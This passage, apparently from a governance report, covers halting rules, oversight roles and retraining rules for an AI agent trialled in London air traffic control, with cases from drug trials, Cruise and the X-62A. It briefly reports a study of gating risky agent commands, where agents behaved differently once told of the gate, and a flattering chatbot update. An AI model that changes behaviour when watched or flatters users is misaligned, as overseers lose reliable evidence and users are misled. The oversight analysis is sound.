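The error rates in the worked test do not reflect this. Under them, halting the trial takes evidence of 18 to 1 but passing the agent takes only 9.5 to 1, so 561 safe recommendations in a row would be enough to pass. The board should not treat that as success. If it swapped the two error rates, the trial would halt at 9.5 to 1 and the agent would pass at 18 to 1. Three unsafe recommendations in the first 263 would then halt the trial, instead of three in the first 103, and the agent would need 720 safe recommendations in a row to pass. Even that would show only that its rate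 of unsafe recommendations was below 0.6 percent, whereas about 1,300 safe recommendations in a row were needed to meet the harm budget.

Medical practice is similar. Ciolino and colleagues recommend formal boundaries for stopping a trial when a treatment works, but leave most decisions about harm to a monitoring board's judgement of benefit and risk. In their example, researchers planned to enrol 1,650 people in a trial of the Alzheimer's drug atabecestat but ended it after enrolling 557, because of serious rises in liver enzymes. They stopped dosing at once but followed the participants for six more months. A London board should likewise keep monitoring the sector after a halt, since controllers may be out of practice.

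Ciolino and colleagues say that a monitoring board can't judge harm without knowing the benefit, because patients may reasonably accept side effects from a drug that helps them. In London the benefit and the risk fall to different people, so the agent's efficiency gives the board less reason to tolerate signs of harm than a drug's benefit would in a medical trial.

### Do sensitive rules end useful trials?

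Developers may object that rules this sensitive will stop trials of good systems. With enough metrics and enough checks, some metric will cross its threshold by chance, and three bad afternoons could end a trial that took years to arrange. The CUSUM's one or two false alarms show that this risk is real.

The objection assumes, however, that a halt ends the trial. Ciolino and colleagues distinguish termination from a temporary pause, during which researchers investigate whether the treatment caused the harm. Under Wald's test, an acceptable agent has about a 5 percent chance of causing a halt. If the halt is a three-day review, the expected loss is 0.15 days. If it ends the trial with 150 days to go, the expected loss is 7.5 days and whatever the board would have learned from them. A rule too prone to false alarms to justify ending a trial can therefore still be suitable for triggering a review.

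The board can build this difference into the rule by pausing the trial the first time the score reaches 2.890 and terminating it only the second time. If a review during the pause finds no fault, the trial resumes with the score at zero. For an acceptable agent, the chance that the score reaches 2.890 is at most 1 in 18 each time, so the chance of termination is at most 1 in 324.

The drawback of restarting is that an unacceptable agent gets a second run. If 0.6 percent of its recommendations are unsafe, it would make about 1,300 more on average before the second crossing, roughly eight of them unsafe. On the harm budget's more favourable assumptions, where controllers miss 2 percent of unsafe recommendations and 1 percent of those become serious, that adds less than a 0.2 percent chance of a serious loss of separation. The board had budgeted 1 percent for the whole trial, which leaves room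 for one second run but not several. It should therefore fix the number of restarts and the maximum length of a review before the trial. Without a time limit, a pause that nobody lifts would end the trial without a verdict.

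## Who may halt a trial, and how binding the criteria should be

A halting rule is useless unless somebody has the authority to apply it and can do so in time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* raises but does not answer the question of who may halt the London trial, and on what basis. The roles it describes suggest an answer, because the controller, the safety officer and the oversight board each see something that the other two miss.

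### Three levels of authority

| Who | Decision | Information needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Reject one recommendation | Where the aircraft are and where the advice would send them | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Safety officer | Suspend the session | Age of the input data, limits of the operating envelope, problems that recur during the session | Minutes |
| Oversight board | Suspend or end the trial | Reviewed events, rates compared with thresholds, reports from the other two | Hours after a serious event, days for a trend |

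The controller has the least time to decide, because two aircraft flying towards each other can close by 15 nautical miles in a minute. The controller therefore can't consult anyone and shouldn't have to justify a rejection before making it. But a controller who rejects a bad turn doesn't know whether a colleague rejected the same one yesterday.

The safety officer can notice a pattern within a session, such as three recommendations in a row based on flight plans that are ten minutes out of date. Each might look reasonable to a controller who is judging them one at a time. The officer can take the recommendations off the screen while the controller carries on with the traffic. The two should not have to agree on whether to suspend, but if the sector is busy they may need to agree on when, because losing the advice halfway through a plan adds work.

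If the officer needlessly suspended 1 session in 50, the trial would lose at most 2 percent of its data. That loss is small enough to let the officer act without asking permission. The controller should have the same power, since the person using the advice may be the first to see that something is wrong with it.

The board can wait for expert reviews when it is judging a trend, but not after a loss of separation. If the officer's suspension holds until the board has met, a slow board delays the trial but exposes no more aircraft to the agent. Anyone in the chain could then stop the agent without anyone else's approval, while restarting it would need approval from the level above.

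*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight in a similar way. The real-time layer corrects single outputs. The systemic layer can retrain or redesign a system, often using days or weeks of data, and the compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts. In London, the controller and the safety officer would belong to the real-time layer, the board to the systemic layer, and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to the compliance layer. The case study describes the CAA's staff only as observers, so the criteria should specify whether an observer can order an immediate halt.

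Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A safety officer who had to telephone a manager before suspending a session would be in that position.

### The data monitoring committee

Many clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who examine the results during the trial and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. Outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed the idea in 1967. They reasoned that people who design and run a trial can't be expected to be fully objective about its early results.

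The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on these committees in 2006. Its draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), gives the agency's more recent thinking. The draft is not yet in effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, so the 2006 guidance still stands.

The sponsor, the company or body responsible for the trial, sets up the committee but should not influence it. Members may be paid for their committee work but should have no other continuing financial tie to the sponsor and no other role in the trial. People with strong known views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. The FDA acknowledges that a very strict definition of independence can exclude the researchers who know most about the subject. It suggests letting the sponsor's staff contribute in limited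 ways, such as attending open sessions that don't discuss the comparative results.

A written charter sets out when the committee meets, what data it sees, how many members make a quorum and which recommendations it can make. All members should agree to the charter before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. It should also state that the committee has no part in redesigning the trial after seeing those results.

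The committee's special advantage is that it sees unblinded data, meaning results separated by treatment group. Suppose 12 of 2,000 older patients in a trial have heart attacks. The doctors and the sponsor see only that total, which may look normal for the patients' age. If the committee sees that 11 of the 12 were taking the new drug, it has good reason to worry. An independent statistician usually prepares the unblinded figures so that the sponsor never handles them.

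The committee only advises, and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. But the sponsor could not ignore a warning in private, because the FDA requires sponsors to investigate safety findings that a committee raises as potentially reportable, and recommends that they tell the agency about every safety recommendation.

The London board appears stronger, since in the case study it decides whether to continue, modify or halt the trial. However, the case study doesn't specify who appoints its members. If most of them were managers at NATS, the board would resemble what the FDA calls a steering committee, which usually includes the sponsor's representatives and therefore should not see results by treatment group.

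### Where the medical model fails for a developer's own trial

The biggest difference between large drug trials and developers' trials of their own AI systems is who holds the evidence. In a large drug trial, doctors at many hospitals record what happens to patients, and many of them don't work for the sponsor. When a developer tests its own AI system, its own software often writes the logs and its own staff decide what counts as an incident. To be independent in practice, an oversight committee would need its own copy of the raw logs, not just the developer's summaries, and an analyst who doesn't report to the developer.

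Blinding also works differently. A London controller will know that the agent is making recommendations, so the committee can't be the only group that knows who received the "treatment". It could still keep the running totals confidential. A controller who knows that one more rejection will pause the trial may hesitate to reject a recommendation, and an expert who knows the same may hesitate to judge a borderline recommendation unsafe.

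A committee that meets every few months would be too slow. The FDA doubts that committees are practical for trials that enrol patients quickly and follow them only briefly. It suggests planned pauses before dose increases, or an independent monitor who can act promptly, for short trials where oversight is critical. London's safety officer could be that monitor, provided someone outside the trial team appoints the officer.

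Companies have more reason to follow a committee's advice when a regulator backs it. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell its product in the US, whereas an AI company that tries a model on its own users may need nobody's approval to release it. OpenAI ran the tests, held the data and made the decision itself when it launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. A committee overseeing a trial at such a company needs the power to suspend it, because the company could too easily ignore a recommendation.

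### The argument for binding criteria

Even an independent board with good data may fail to stop when it should. The case for binding it in advance has four premises.

1. During a trial, a board is under pressure to continue.
2. Evidence of harm is usually open to more than one interpretation.
3. People under pressure tend to choose the interpretation that lets them do what the pressure favours.
4. Before the trial, a board can judge what ought to stop it more fairly than it can once results have arrived.

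If all four are true, the board should fix its halting rules beforehand and give up the right to waive them.

The first premise is plausible when people have spent years preparing a trial or have announced a date for the next stage. It doesn't always hold, because after a widely reported accident most of the pressure may be to stop. The second is hard to dispute. If the agent gives unsafe advice in a thunderstorm, one board member can blame the agent and another the storm, and both may be partly right. The third describes a tendency that some boards will resist, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones.

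The fourth is the weakest. A board that wants its trial to succeed has the same motive when it writes the rules, and it can protect the trial by making them lax. But at that stage it doesn't know which results it will need to excuse. Following a bad threshold protects nobody, so binding rules work best if someone with no stake in the trial has to approve them.

A rule can also be more or less binding. It might only oblige the board to meet and discuss the event, require a halt unless the board publishes its reasons for continuing, or require a halt with no exceptions. The last seems best for the most serious events, because a board that is good at reinterpreting evidence will also be good at justifying a decision to continue.

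### Events that no rule foresaw

One objection to binding criteria is that an unprecedented trial will produce events that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Pilots might begin to question clearances that sound unlike a human controller's, or controllers in a neighbouring sector might complain that aircraft keep arriving in bunches. No threshold covers either event, so a board that treated its list of rules as complete would continue the trial.

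This is a good objection to rules that settle every decision, but the board can adopt binding rules that only require stopping. The trial must stop if any stopping criterion is met, and the board may also stop it for any other reason it finds good enough. The board then cannot use unforeseen events as an excuse to waive a rule, or the lack of a rule as an excuse to ignore a danger.

A binding rule will cause some needless halts, which are tolerable if they are short. A harder case is when stopping is itself dangerous, such as when patients can't safely give up a drug overnight. The rule should then let the people in charge choose a safe way and time to stop, within a stated limit, but not let them cancel the halt.

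The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel gives a broader reason for combining firmness with flexibility, which is that some hazards of a new technology become known only through use. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he therefore treats the introduction of a new technology into society as an experiment and proposes 16 conditions for doing this responsibly. Several require those responsible to monitor the experiment, contain its risks, scale it up gradually, keep its set-up flexible, and be able and willing to adapt or stop it. Others require a clear division of responsibilities, approval by democratically legitimate bodies, and subjects who are informed, have some influence and can withdraw.

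The London trial should be fairly easy to stop, since the controller can work without the agent. Someone must also be willing to stop it, and binding rules are a way to secure that willingness. Withdrawal is a much bigger problem because passengers can't opt out, which makes it more important that a public authority approves the trial and can end it.

### The sixth dose in Rennes

A French drug trial is a test case for whether a minimum rule plus discretion is enough. In January 2016 the research company Biotrial was giving BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug made by the Portuguese firm Bial, to healthy volunteers in Rennes. Of the eight people in the group that started that month, six were to receive 50 milligrams a day for ten days and two were to receive a placebo.

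Two government inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), examined the trial's stopping criteria in *Enquête sur des incidents graves*. The protocol required the organisers to stop raising the dose if at least four of the eight volunteers had "severe" reactions of the same kind that were related to the drug. A severe reaction was one that prevented normal activities. Only six of the eight received the drug, so the rule would apply only after two-thirds of those six had been affected. Some other protocols set the limit at a third of the group.

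The protocol had no stopping rule for "serious" events, which threaten life or put someone in hospital, and no rule for when to stop giving the drug to people already in a group. But its criteria were explicitly a minimum. On paper, the sponsor and the investigators had to stop if the criteria were met, and could stop at any time before then.

On the evening of Sunday 10 January, after the fifth dose, one volunteer became seriously ill. At 8.23 p.m. a Biotrial doctor asked for a transfer to hospital, and the accompanying letter mentioned a possible link with the drug. The doctor due to give the next morning's doses heard about the transfer within twenty minutes, and learned at about 7.55 a.m. that the night doctor had refused to take the patient back. Dosing began at 8, and nobody called the hospital for news until about 9.

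By then the patient had been in a worrying condition all night. His consciousness score, out of 15, fell from 14 shortly after 5 a.m. to 8 just before 10. Members of the team told the inspectors that they had expected him to return, that the hospital hadn't called, and that nobody had raised the question of stopping the trial. Biotrial had many written procedures, but the inspectors found none for this situation.

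Biotrial stopped dosing that afternoon, and the volunteer died a few days later. According to the French medicines agency (ANSM)'s *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), four of the other five people who received the drug also developed neurological symptoms, and two still had symptoms when they left hospital. It is unknown whether missing the sixth dose would have spared them, because they had already taken five, the same number as the man who died.

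Biotrial rejected the criticism, arguing that no rule obliged it to ask about the patient, that the hospital's doctors had a duty to inform it, and that nobody had established the cause of the illness when dosing began. D’Autume and Duhamel agreed that the regulations didn't specify what to do, but held that the duty to protect the volunteers required Biotrial to find out how the patient was.

Biotrial's third point supports the premise about interpretation. The cause of a first serious event will rarely be established by the next morning, so a team that waits for proof will give the next dose. The case gives less support to the premise about pressure. The inspectors objected to leaving safety measures to sponsors and investigators, who also have a business to run, but the staff's accounts describe a routine that continued because nobody interrupted it.

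Adding discretion to the rules is therefore not enough if nothing prompts anyone to use it. A better rule would have withheld the next dose from everyone until a named doctor had spoken to the hospital and recorded a decision. In London, the equivalent rule would bar the next session after any loss of separation until a named board member had watched the recording and signed a decision. The people writing such a rule don't need to foresee what will go wrong, because the rule only requires someone to review what happened before the trial continues.

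The volunteers could have withdrawn from the trial that morning, and the consent form promised them any significant new information, but nobody told them about the man's condition before they took the sixth dose. Biotrial and Bial informed the medicines agency on 14 January, three days after dosing had stopped. Their contract had not clearly divided responsibility for reporting between them.

### What California's regulator didn't see

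Reviewing a trial before continuing it works only if the reviewers have evidence to examine. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running a commercial driverless taxi service in San Francisco in 2023. This was a deployment rather than a trial, but the regulator faced the same problem an oversight board would.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives the official account of a collision involving a Cruise car. At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October, another vehicle struck a pedestrian, who fell into the Cruise car's path. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour.

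Cruise met the department the next day. According to the order, the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and Cruise didn't mention the second movement. The department learned of it from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

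A Cruise spokesperson disputed this, telling CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol supported the department's version. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that a law firm Cruise hired to review the events did not conclude that the company had intentionally misled regulators. The firm found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had interfered and employees had not pointed out what the video showed. Jalopnik's *GM's Cruise Didn't Admit To Pedestrian Crash* adds that over 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Fortune (2024) reports that the review also criticised an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

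On either account, public safety depended for a time on whether a video played properly in a meeting. An oversight board can avoid this by receiving recordings directly and treating missing information as a reason to halt. In London, the rule might be that the trial pauses unless the board has the complete radar, voice and recommendation records within 24 hours of a serious event. The pause would apply whether the delay was deliberate or accidental, so an operator would gain nothing by withholding records.

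Missing footage explains only part of the wait, however. The order came 22 days after the accident and 11 days after the full video arrived. By 3 October the department knew that a driverless car had run over a pedestrian. A rule that suspended driverless operation after any such event, until the regulator had reviewed all the footage, would have applied that day on undisputed facts. It would also have applied to crashes that no driver could have avoided. Suspending operation after such crashes is reasonable in a small trial, but harder to justify for a service that many people use.

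The California DMV could suspend Cruise's driverless testing permit on a general finding that the vehicles were unsafe. It didn't need a specific rule about a car that drags a pedestrian while trying to park safely, which probably no one would have written. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* also quotes a provision under which the department "shall immediately suspend or revoke" a permit if a manufacturer's practices make this necessary for public safety. Under this provision, the regulator decides whether there is a danger, but must act if it finds one.

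Other features of the Californian system are worth copying. Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension stayed in force in the meantime. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, the suspension had no set length, and Cruise could keep testing with a safety driver in the car. Similarly, a halt in London could return the agent to a shadow trial, so that experts could keep studying its advice.

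### Regulators' powers under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers test certain high-risk systems in the real world outside a regulatory sandbox (a controlled test environment that an authority supervises) if a market surveillance authority has approved the plan. The developer must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the danger. If the developer can't reduce the danger, it must suspend the test until it can, or end it.

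Under Article 76, the authority may itself suspend or end the test, or require changes to any aspect of it, if it learns of a serious incident or has other grounds to think that the conditions for testing are not being met. The authority can choose whether to act, whereas the developer is under a duty that favours stopping.

As adopted in 2024, these provisions would probably not have covered an air traffic trial. Article 60 applied to the uses in Annex III, whose entry on critical infrastructure lists road traffic, digital infrastructure and supplies such as water and electricity, but not air traffic. The Act left civil aviation largely to aviation safety legislation. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a board planning a trial in a member state should check the current wording of both articles.

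The Act doesn't govern a trial in British airspace. NATS and the CAA would therefore have to agree in writing, before the first session, that the CAA can stop the trial at once and that the agent stays off while NATS contests the decision.

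## Changing the system or the criteria during a trial

After a halt, the people running a trial usually want to change something before they resume it. The developers may have found a fault they can fix with more training, or the controllers may want to see recommendations sooner. The board then has to decide how much of the evidence it collected before the change still applies.

### How much evidence survives each change

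The board can narrow the operating envelope, change the interface or supervision, retrain the agent, or change a threshold. Each of these changes affects a different part of the record.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | Evidence that lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower envelope | Results from traffic that the new envelope allows | Results from traffic outside it |
| New interface or supervision | How often the agent is wrong | How often controllers notice; overrides; workload |
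| Retrained agent | Quality of the data feed; accuracy of the twin; how controllers perform without the agent | How often the agent is wrong, and which of its errors controllers catch |
| Altered threshold | Every measurement | The error rates of the decision rule |

Narrowing the envelope does the least damage to the evidence already collected. If 9,000 of 15,000 recommendations came in quiet hours and the board now restricts the agent to quiet hours, those 9,000 still count. But boards tend to narrow the envelope after bad results, which can make the remaining record look better than it should. If one windy afternoon produced a third of the unsafe recommendations, excluding windy afternoons lowers the recorded rate of unsafe recommendations by about a third, even if the wind didn't cause them. The board should therefore ask for an explanation of why wind matters, and should judge the narrower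 envelope mainly on new data.

A new interface doesn't change the frozen policy, so the board can keep its estimate of the agent's error rate, but it has to measure again how often controllers notice the agent's errors. The error rate may still shift a little if controllers accept more advice, because that changes the traffic the agent advises on.

Retraining the system doesn't change the controllers' habits, but it may change the kinds of errors the system makes, and how many errors the controllers catch depends on what those errors look like.

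### A fault found after 15,000 recommendations

In an invented case, by day 125 of the London trial the agent has made 15,000 recommendations, and experts have judged 36 of them unsafe. In 15 of those, the agent made the same mistake of sending a heavy aircraft up through another aircraft's level as if it climbed like a light one. The developers retrain the agent to correct this. The remaining 55 days of the trial are enough for another 6,600 recommendations.

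The developers might propose dropping the 15 and carrying the other 21 forward. That would lower the unsafe rate from 0.24 to 0.14 percent, well below the harm budget's limit of 0.23 percent. But this adjustment assumes that retraining removed the fault completely and changed nothing else, which nobody can take for granted with a neural network.

The cautious alternative is to start again from zero, but then the trial may never finish. If faults that need retraining turn up at random, once per 15,000 recommendations on average, each attempt at an unbroken run of 21,600 has a 24 percent chance of succeeding, and the board would need about 400 days on average to get one. The developers would also have a reason to leave small faults unfixed.

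The halting rule's score should be reset to zero for the new version in any case, because a long good record slows Wald's test here just as it does when traffic drifts. After 36 unsafe recommendations in 15,000, the score is about −20.5. If the new version were unsafe 0.6 percent of the time, the test would need about 9,000 more recommendations to halt the trial, and only 6,600 remain. Starting from zero, it would need about 1,100.

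Unsafe recommendations made before the change, however, still count against the harm budget. On its more favourable assumptions, the budget allowed 50 in the whole trial, and the old version made 36. A new version with a rate of 0.14 percent would make about 9 in the remaining 55 days, bringing the total to about 45, which is within the budget. In a fresh run of 180 days it would make about 30, bringing the total to about 66, which is over the budget. A board that starts again is therefore asking for a larger budget, and the regulator that approved the original one should decide whether to grant it.

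### Predicting live behaviour from a log

Of the options between pooling the two versions' results and restarting the trial, replaying logged traffic through both versions takes the least work. The developers compare the two versions' recommendations for each of the 15,000 recorded situations. If the recommendations match in 14,400 cases, the experts' judgements of those still apply, and the experts have only 600 new recommendations to review. The developers should keep part of the log out of the retraining, since a version that has trained on a situation may handle it unusually well.

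*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far such predictions hold. They studied an AI agent that runs commands on an isolated test computer while a second model scores how risky each command is. They wanted to use a log of 7,200 runs, in which no command was blocked, to predict what would happen if a gate refused the riskiest commands and let the agent try something else. They defined harm as the agent executing something the test computer's policy forbids.

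The researchers could use a logged run as it was if the gate would not have refused any of its commands. The other logs were usable only up to the first command the gate would have refused, because no commands were refused in the original runs. The researchers had saved the state of the computer before each high-scoring command, so they restored it, refused the command and let the agent continue from there.

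| | Laxer gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would act | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate possible from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate predicted with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate observed live | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers had stated in advance that they would approve a gate only if harm was at most 25 percent and the agent still succeeded at its task at least 37 percent of the time, both with 95 percent confidence. They couldn't decide on either gate from the log alone. With the reruns, they rejected the laxer gate and approved the stricter one, and the live runs led to the same decisions. Once the log existed, the reruns took 15 percent as many agent calls as testing both gates live. Counting every refusal as the end of the run would have put the laxer gate's harm at 24.5 percent and made it look acceptable.

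These predictions are close, although live harm was slightly higher than predicted in all four comparisons of this kind that Zhao and colleagues made. But they were predicting the effects of changes to the rules around the agent. When they replaced the model itself, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, all of which the old model had reproduced. Replay therefore gave them no information about the new model, and they did not estimate its harm rate.

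The London case is a change of model, so that failure is the more relevant result. It is probably too pessimistic for London, because a language model can word a command in countless ways, while the London policy picks from a short list of turns and levels. Still, if two versions agree on 96 percent of single recommendations and their disagreements are independent, they would agree throughout a session of 120 recommendations less than 1 percent of the time. Once they differ, the recorded traffic no longer shows what would have followed from the new version's advice. Replay can therefore help estimate how often the new version is wrong in situations like the logged ones, but it cannot forecast how that version's sessions would unfold.

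The digital twin could serve as the saved computer, restarting the traffic wherever the two versions disagree. But the study warns that if restored runs can differ from live ones by up to some amount, the predicted harm rate can be wrong by that amount times the share of runs that needed rerunning. If the versions disagree in 4 percent of situations and the twin could misjudge 5 percent of those, the error could reach 0.2 percentage points. The gap between 0.14 percent and the limit of 0.23 percent is less than half that, so no number of simulations would settle whether the harm rate is below the limit.

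The study also found that when the researchers told the agent about a gate that would end a run at a risky command, the share of runs that ended this way rose by 7 percentage points. The London policy reads only traffic data and can't react to being watched, but a language model might, so a board testing one should not assume that it will behave the same way when oversight changes.

### Retesting, shadow running and discounting

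Replay covers only situations that the old version met, so the retrained agent should also repeat its entry examination, on exercises that the developers haven't seen. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, one perceived safety error is often enough to lower a grade severely, so the examination has some chance of exposing a skill that retraining has damaged.

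A shadow run then tests the new version on current traffic, which can take a long time. The entry check suggested earlier, 1,300 recommendations with none unsafe, takes only 11 days, but a version with a true unsafe rate of 0.14 percent would have only a 16 percent chance of passing. If the board tolerates some unsafe recommendations and requires 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.23 percent, the same version would have about an even chance of passing after 7,400 recommendations, or two months.

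The board can shorten this by counting each old recommendation as a fraction of a new one, based on how similar it believes the two versions are. Suppose the new version makes 12 unsafe recommendations in its first 3,000, or 0.4 percent. If the old record, excluding errors from the fault that was fixed, is given half weight, the combined rate is 0.21 percent, which is within the limit, but at one-fifth weight the rate rises to 0.27 percent, which is over it.

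No measurement gives the correct weight, so whoever chooses it after seeing the 12 also chooses the verdict. The board should set the weight before the new version goes live, perhaps with a rule based on the agreement found in replay. If the agreement is poor, the weight should be zero.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of medical devices face this problem whenever they improve an authorised product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lets them settle much of it beforehand. The manufacturer lists in its original application the specific changes it expects to make, describes how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's August 2025 reissue of the guidance keeps these three parts.

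Several of the recommendations would suit a trial board. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance and tests on data kept apart from training. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one, because small losses add up. If a board tolerated a loss of 2 points per update and compared each version only with its predecessor, five updates could lower performance by 10 points. If a change fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't implement the change. It may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. A board that copies this exception should have someone other than the developers confirm the cause.

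In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe such a change to Fibresolve, their software for recognising a scarring lung disease in CT scans. The new version also considers age, sex and lung capacity. The developers had committed to accepting a loss of no more than 10 percentage points, and they ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6 percent of patients with the disease, up from 41.0 percent, and correctly cleared 88.0 percent of the others, up from 86.6 percent. The old version remains in use for patients whose lung capacity is unknown.

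The versions agreed on 96.7 percent of patients, so the comparison depends on the ten people on whom they disagreed. Judging by the figures, the new version was right about eight of them. The margin was also generous, since a fall of 10 points from 41 would have meant missing about a quarter of the cases the old version found. Even so, replay is more trustworthy here than in London, because a scan stays the same whatever the software concludes.

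*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers could not identify the barriers, but one may be that manufacturers struggle to foresee their own changes. EU law allows something similar. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined it in advance, though the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

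A London board can list the kinds of change it will allow, such as retraining to correct one type of recommendation, and the tests each must pass, even though it too can't list the faults it will find. Any other change would go back to the regulator.

### New software between flights

Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US Air Force Test Pilot School and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, the school's experimental F-16 fighter. The tests ended with mock dogfights against a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, the team retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed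 the aircraft overnight for the next morning. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) adds that crews could switch between versions of an agent in the air.

The team could work this fast because its safety argument relied on parts that stayed the same. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", dating from the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that the team did not change the trips, and that no test carried more risk than normal F-16 flying. The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

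*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how new agents went through simulation in software, and then simulation with aircraft hardware, before they flew. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that connected the agents to the aircraft, coordinated the changes from all the teams before each flight and checked safety and training rules in the software. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives one developer's targets, including winning more than 90 percent of offensive simulated fights and breaking off any engagement below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. It is unclear how much of this sequence each overnight version repeated.

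London could copy the arrangement by running every recommendation through the simple separation check suggested earlier and leaving that check unchanged whenever the agent is retrained. The check would be weaker than the safety trips because it has to predict where two aircraft will be several minutes later, while the trips respond to the aircraft's own speed, height and attitude, which instruments measure directly. A change to the check would need much more scrutiny than a change to the agent. The Test Pilot School evaluated stronger constraints of this sort separately in 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*.

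The two programmes also have different aims. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said the purpose was to establish a way of testing such agents safely. The software changed every few flights, so no version built up much of a record, but the team didn't need one. The London board has to reach a verdict on a particular version, so it can allow perhaps one or two retrainings and should have the developers hold minor improvements until after the trial.

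### When a threshold may move

Thresholds exist to stop people from explaining away bad results, so a revision is harmless if it could not have been used to explain one away.

One legitimate ground for revising a criterion during a trial is a reason unrelated to the trial's results. For example, the regulator may change the separation minimum, or another trial may show that controllers miss more errors than the board assumed. To test a reason, the board can ask whether it would have made the same revision if the results had been the opposite. This test can fail because results influence where people look for reasons. Suppose the count of unsafe recommendations reaches 49 when the limit is 50, and someone then finds an arithmetical mistake that made the limit too strict. The mistake may be real, but nobody was looking for mistakes that made the limit too loose. The board should therefore have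 someone who hasn't seen the results check all the criteria, and it should adopt the corrections whether they tighten or loosen the criteria.

As with provisional thresholds, the board may make any halting threshold stricter at any time. A new threshold is stricter if it halts the trial in every case where the old one would have, and in some others. Lowering the permitted override rate may not meet this definition, because it gives controllers a reason to accept bad advice. Stricter thresholds cause more needless halts, and an opponent of the trial could use a series of small changes to end it, so the board should publish its reason for each change.

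Loosening a threshold because of the trial's own results is acceptable only under a procedure written beforehand, like the scheduled reviews proposed for provisional thresholds. Similarly, the FDA expects that altering an authorised change plan will generally require a new application. If the board has no such procedure and becomes convinced a threshold is absurd, it can close the current stage under the old rule, record that the agent failed it, and propose a new stage with a new threshold. The data that prompted the change should not count towards passing the new threshold.

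The same restrictions apply to changing definitions. If a board keeps its limit of 50 but decides in month five that late recommendations no longer count as unsafe, it has loosened the limit.

### Restarting after a pause

Before the London trial resumes with a retrained agent, the board should require four things.

1. **The developers have found the cause.** They should be able to reproduce the fault at will and make it disappear by removing what they think caused it. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes engineers on a later X-62A project recreating in simulation what an agent had done in flight, then testing a correction within hours. After a rate trigger there may be no single fault, and the review may conclude that the count was chance. The board should then resume only under the limited restarts it set beforehand.

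2. **The remedy works on cases that the developers did not train on.** Correcting the 15 logged climbs proves little if those climbs were the training material. The developers could generate 300 variations in the twin, with other weights, winds and crossing angles. If the fault never recurs, its rate in such cases is probably below 1 percent.

3. **Someone has looked for similar faults.** An agent that misjudges how heavy aircraft climb may also misjudge how they descend or turn. This search should extend to whatever the remedy might have disturbed. An agent that has learned to hold heavy aircraft down, for example, might start leaving them below the level that the next sector expects.

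4. **Monitoring is closer at first.** The agent could return in quiet hours with a second controller, while experts review every recommendation instead of a sample. The board should state when this ends, for instance after 1,300 recommendations with no recurrence of the fault.

The controllers also need to know what has changed. The FDA asks manufacturers to tell users about differences in performance and about known problems that an update addresses. In London, a controller who has spent weeks watching for bad climbs may keep watching for them and pay less attention to the new version's errors.

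Pilots can find faults that no metric covers. Shield AI reports that pilots on early X-62A flights noticed its agent closing in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb relating closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. The company says later tests were immediately more precise and safer, but gives no figures. The board should ask for such figures when it considers a restart in London.

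## When a trial should end or be widened

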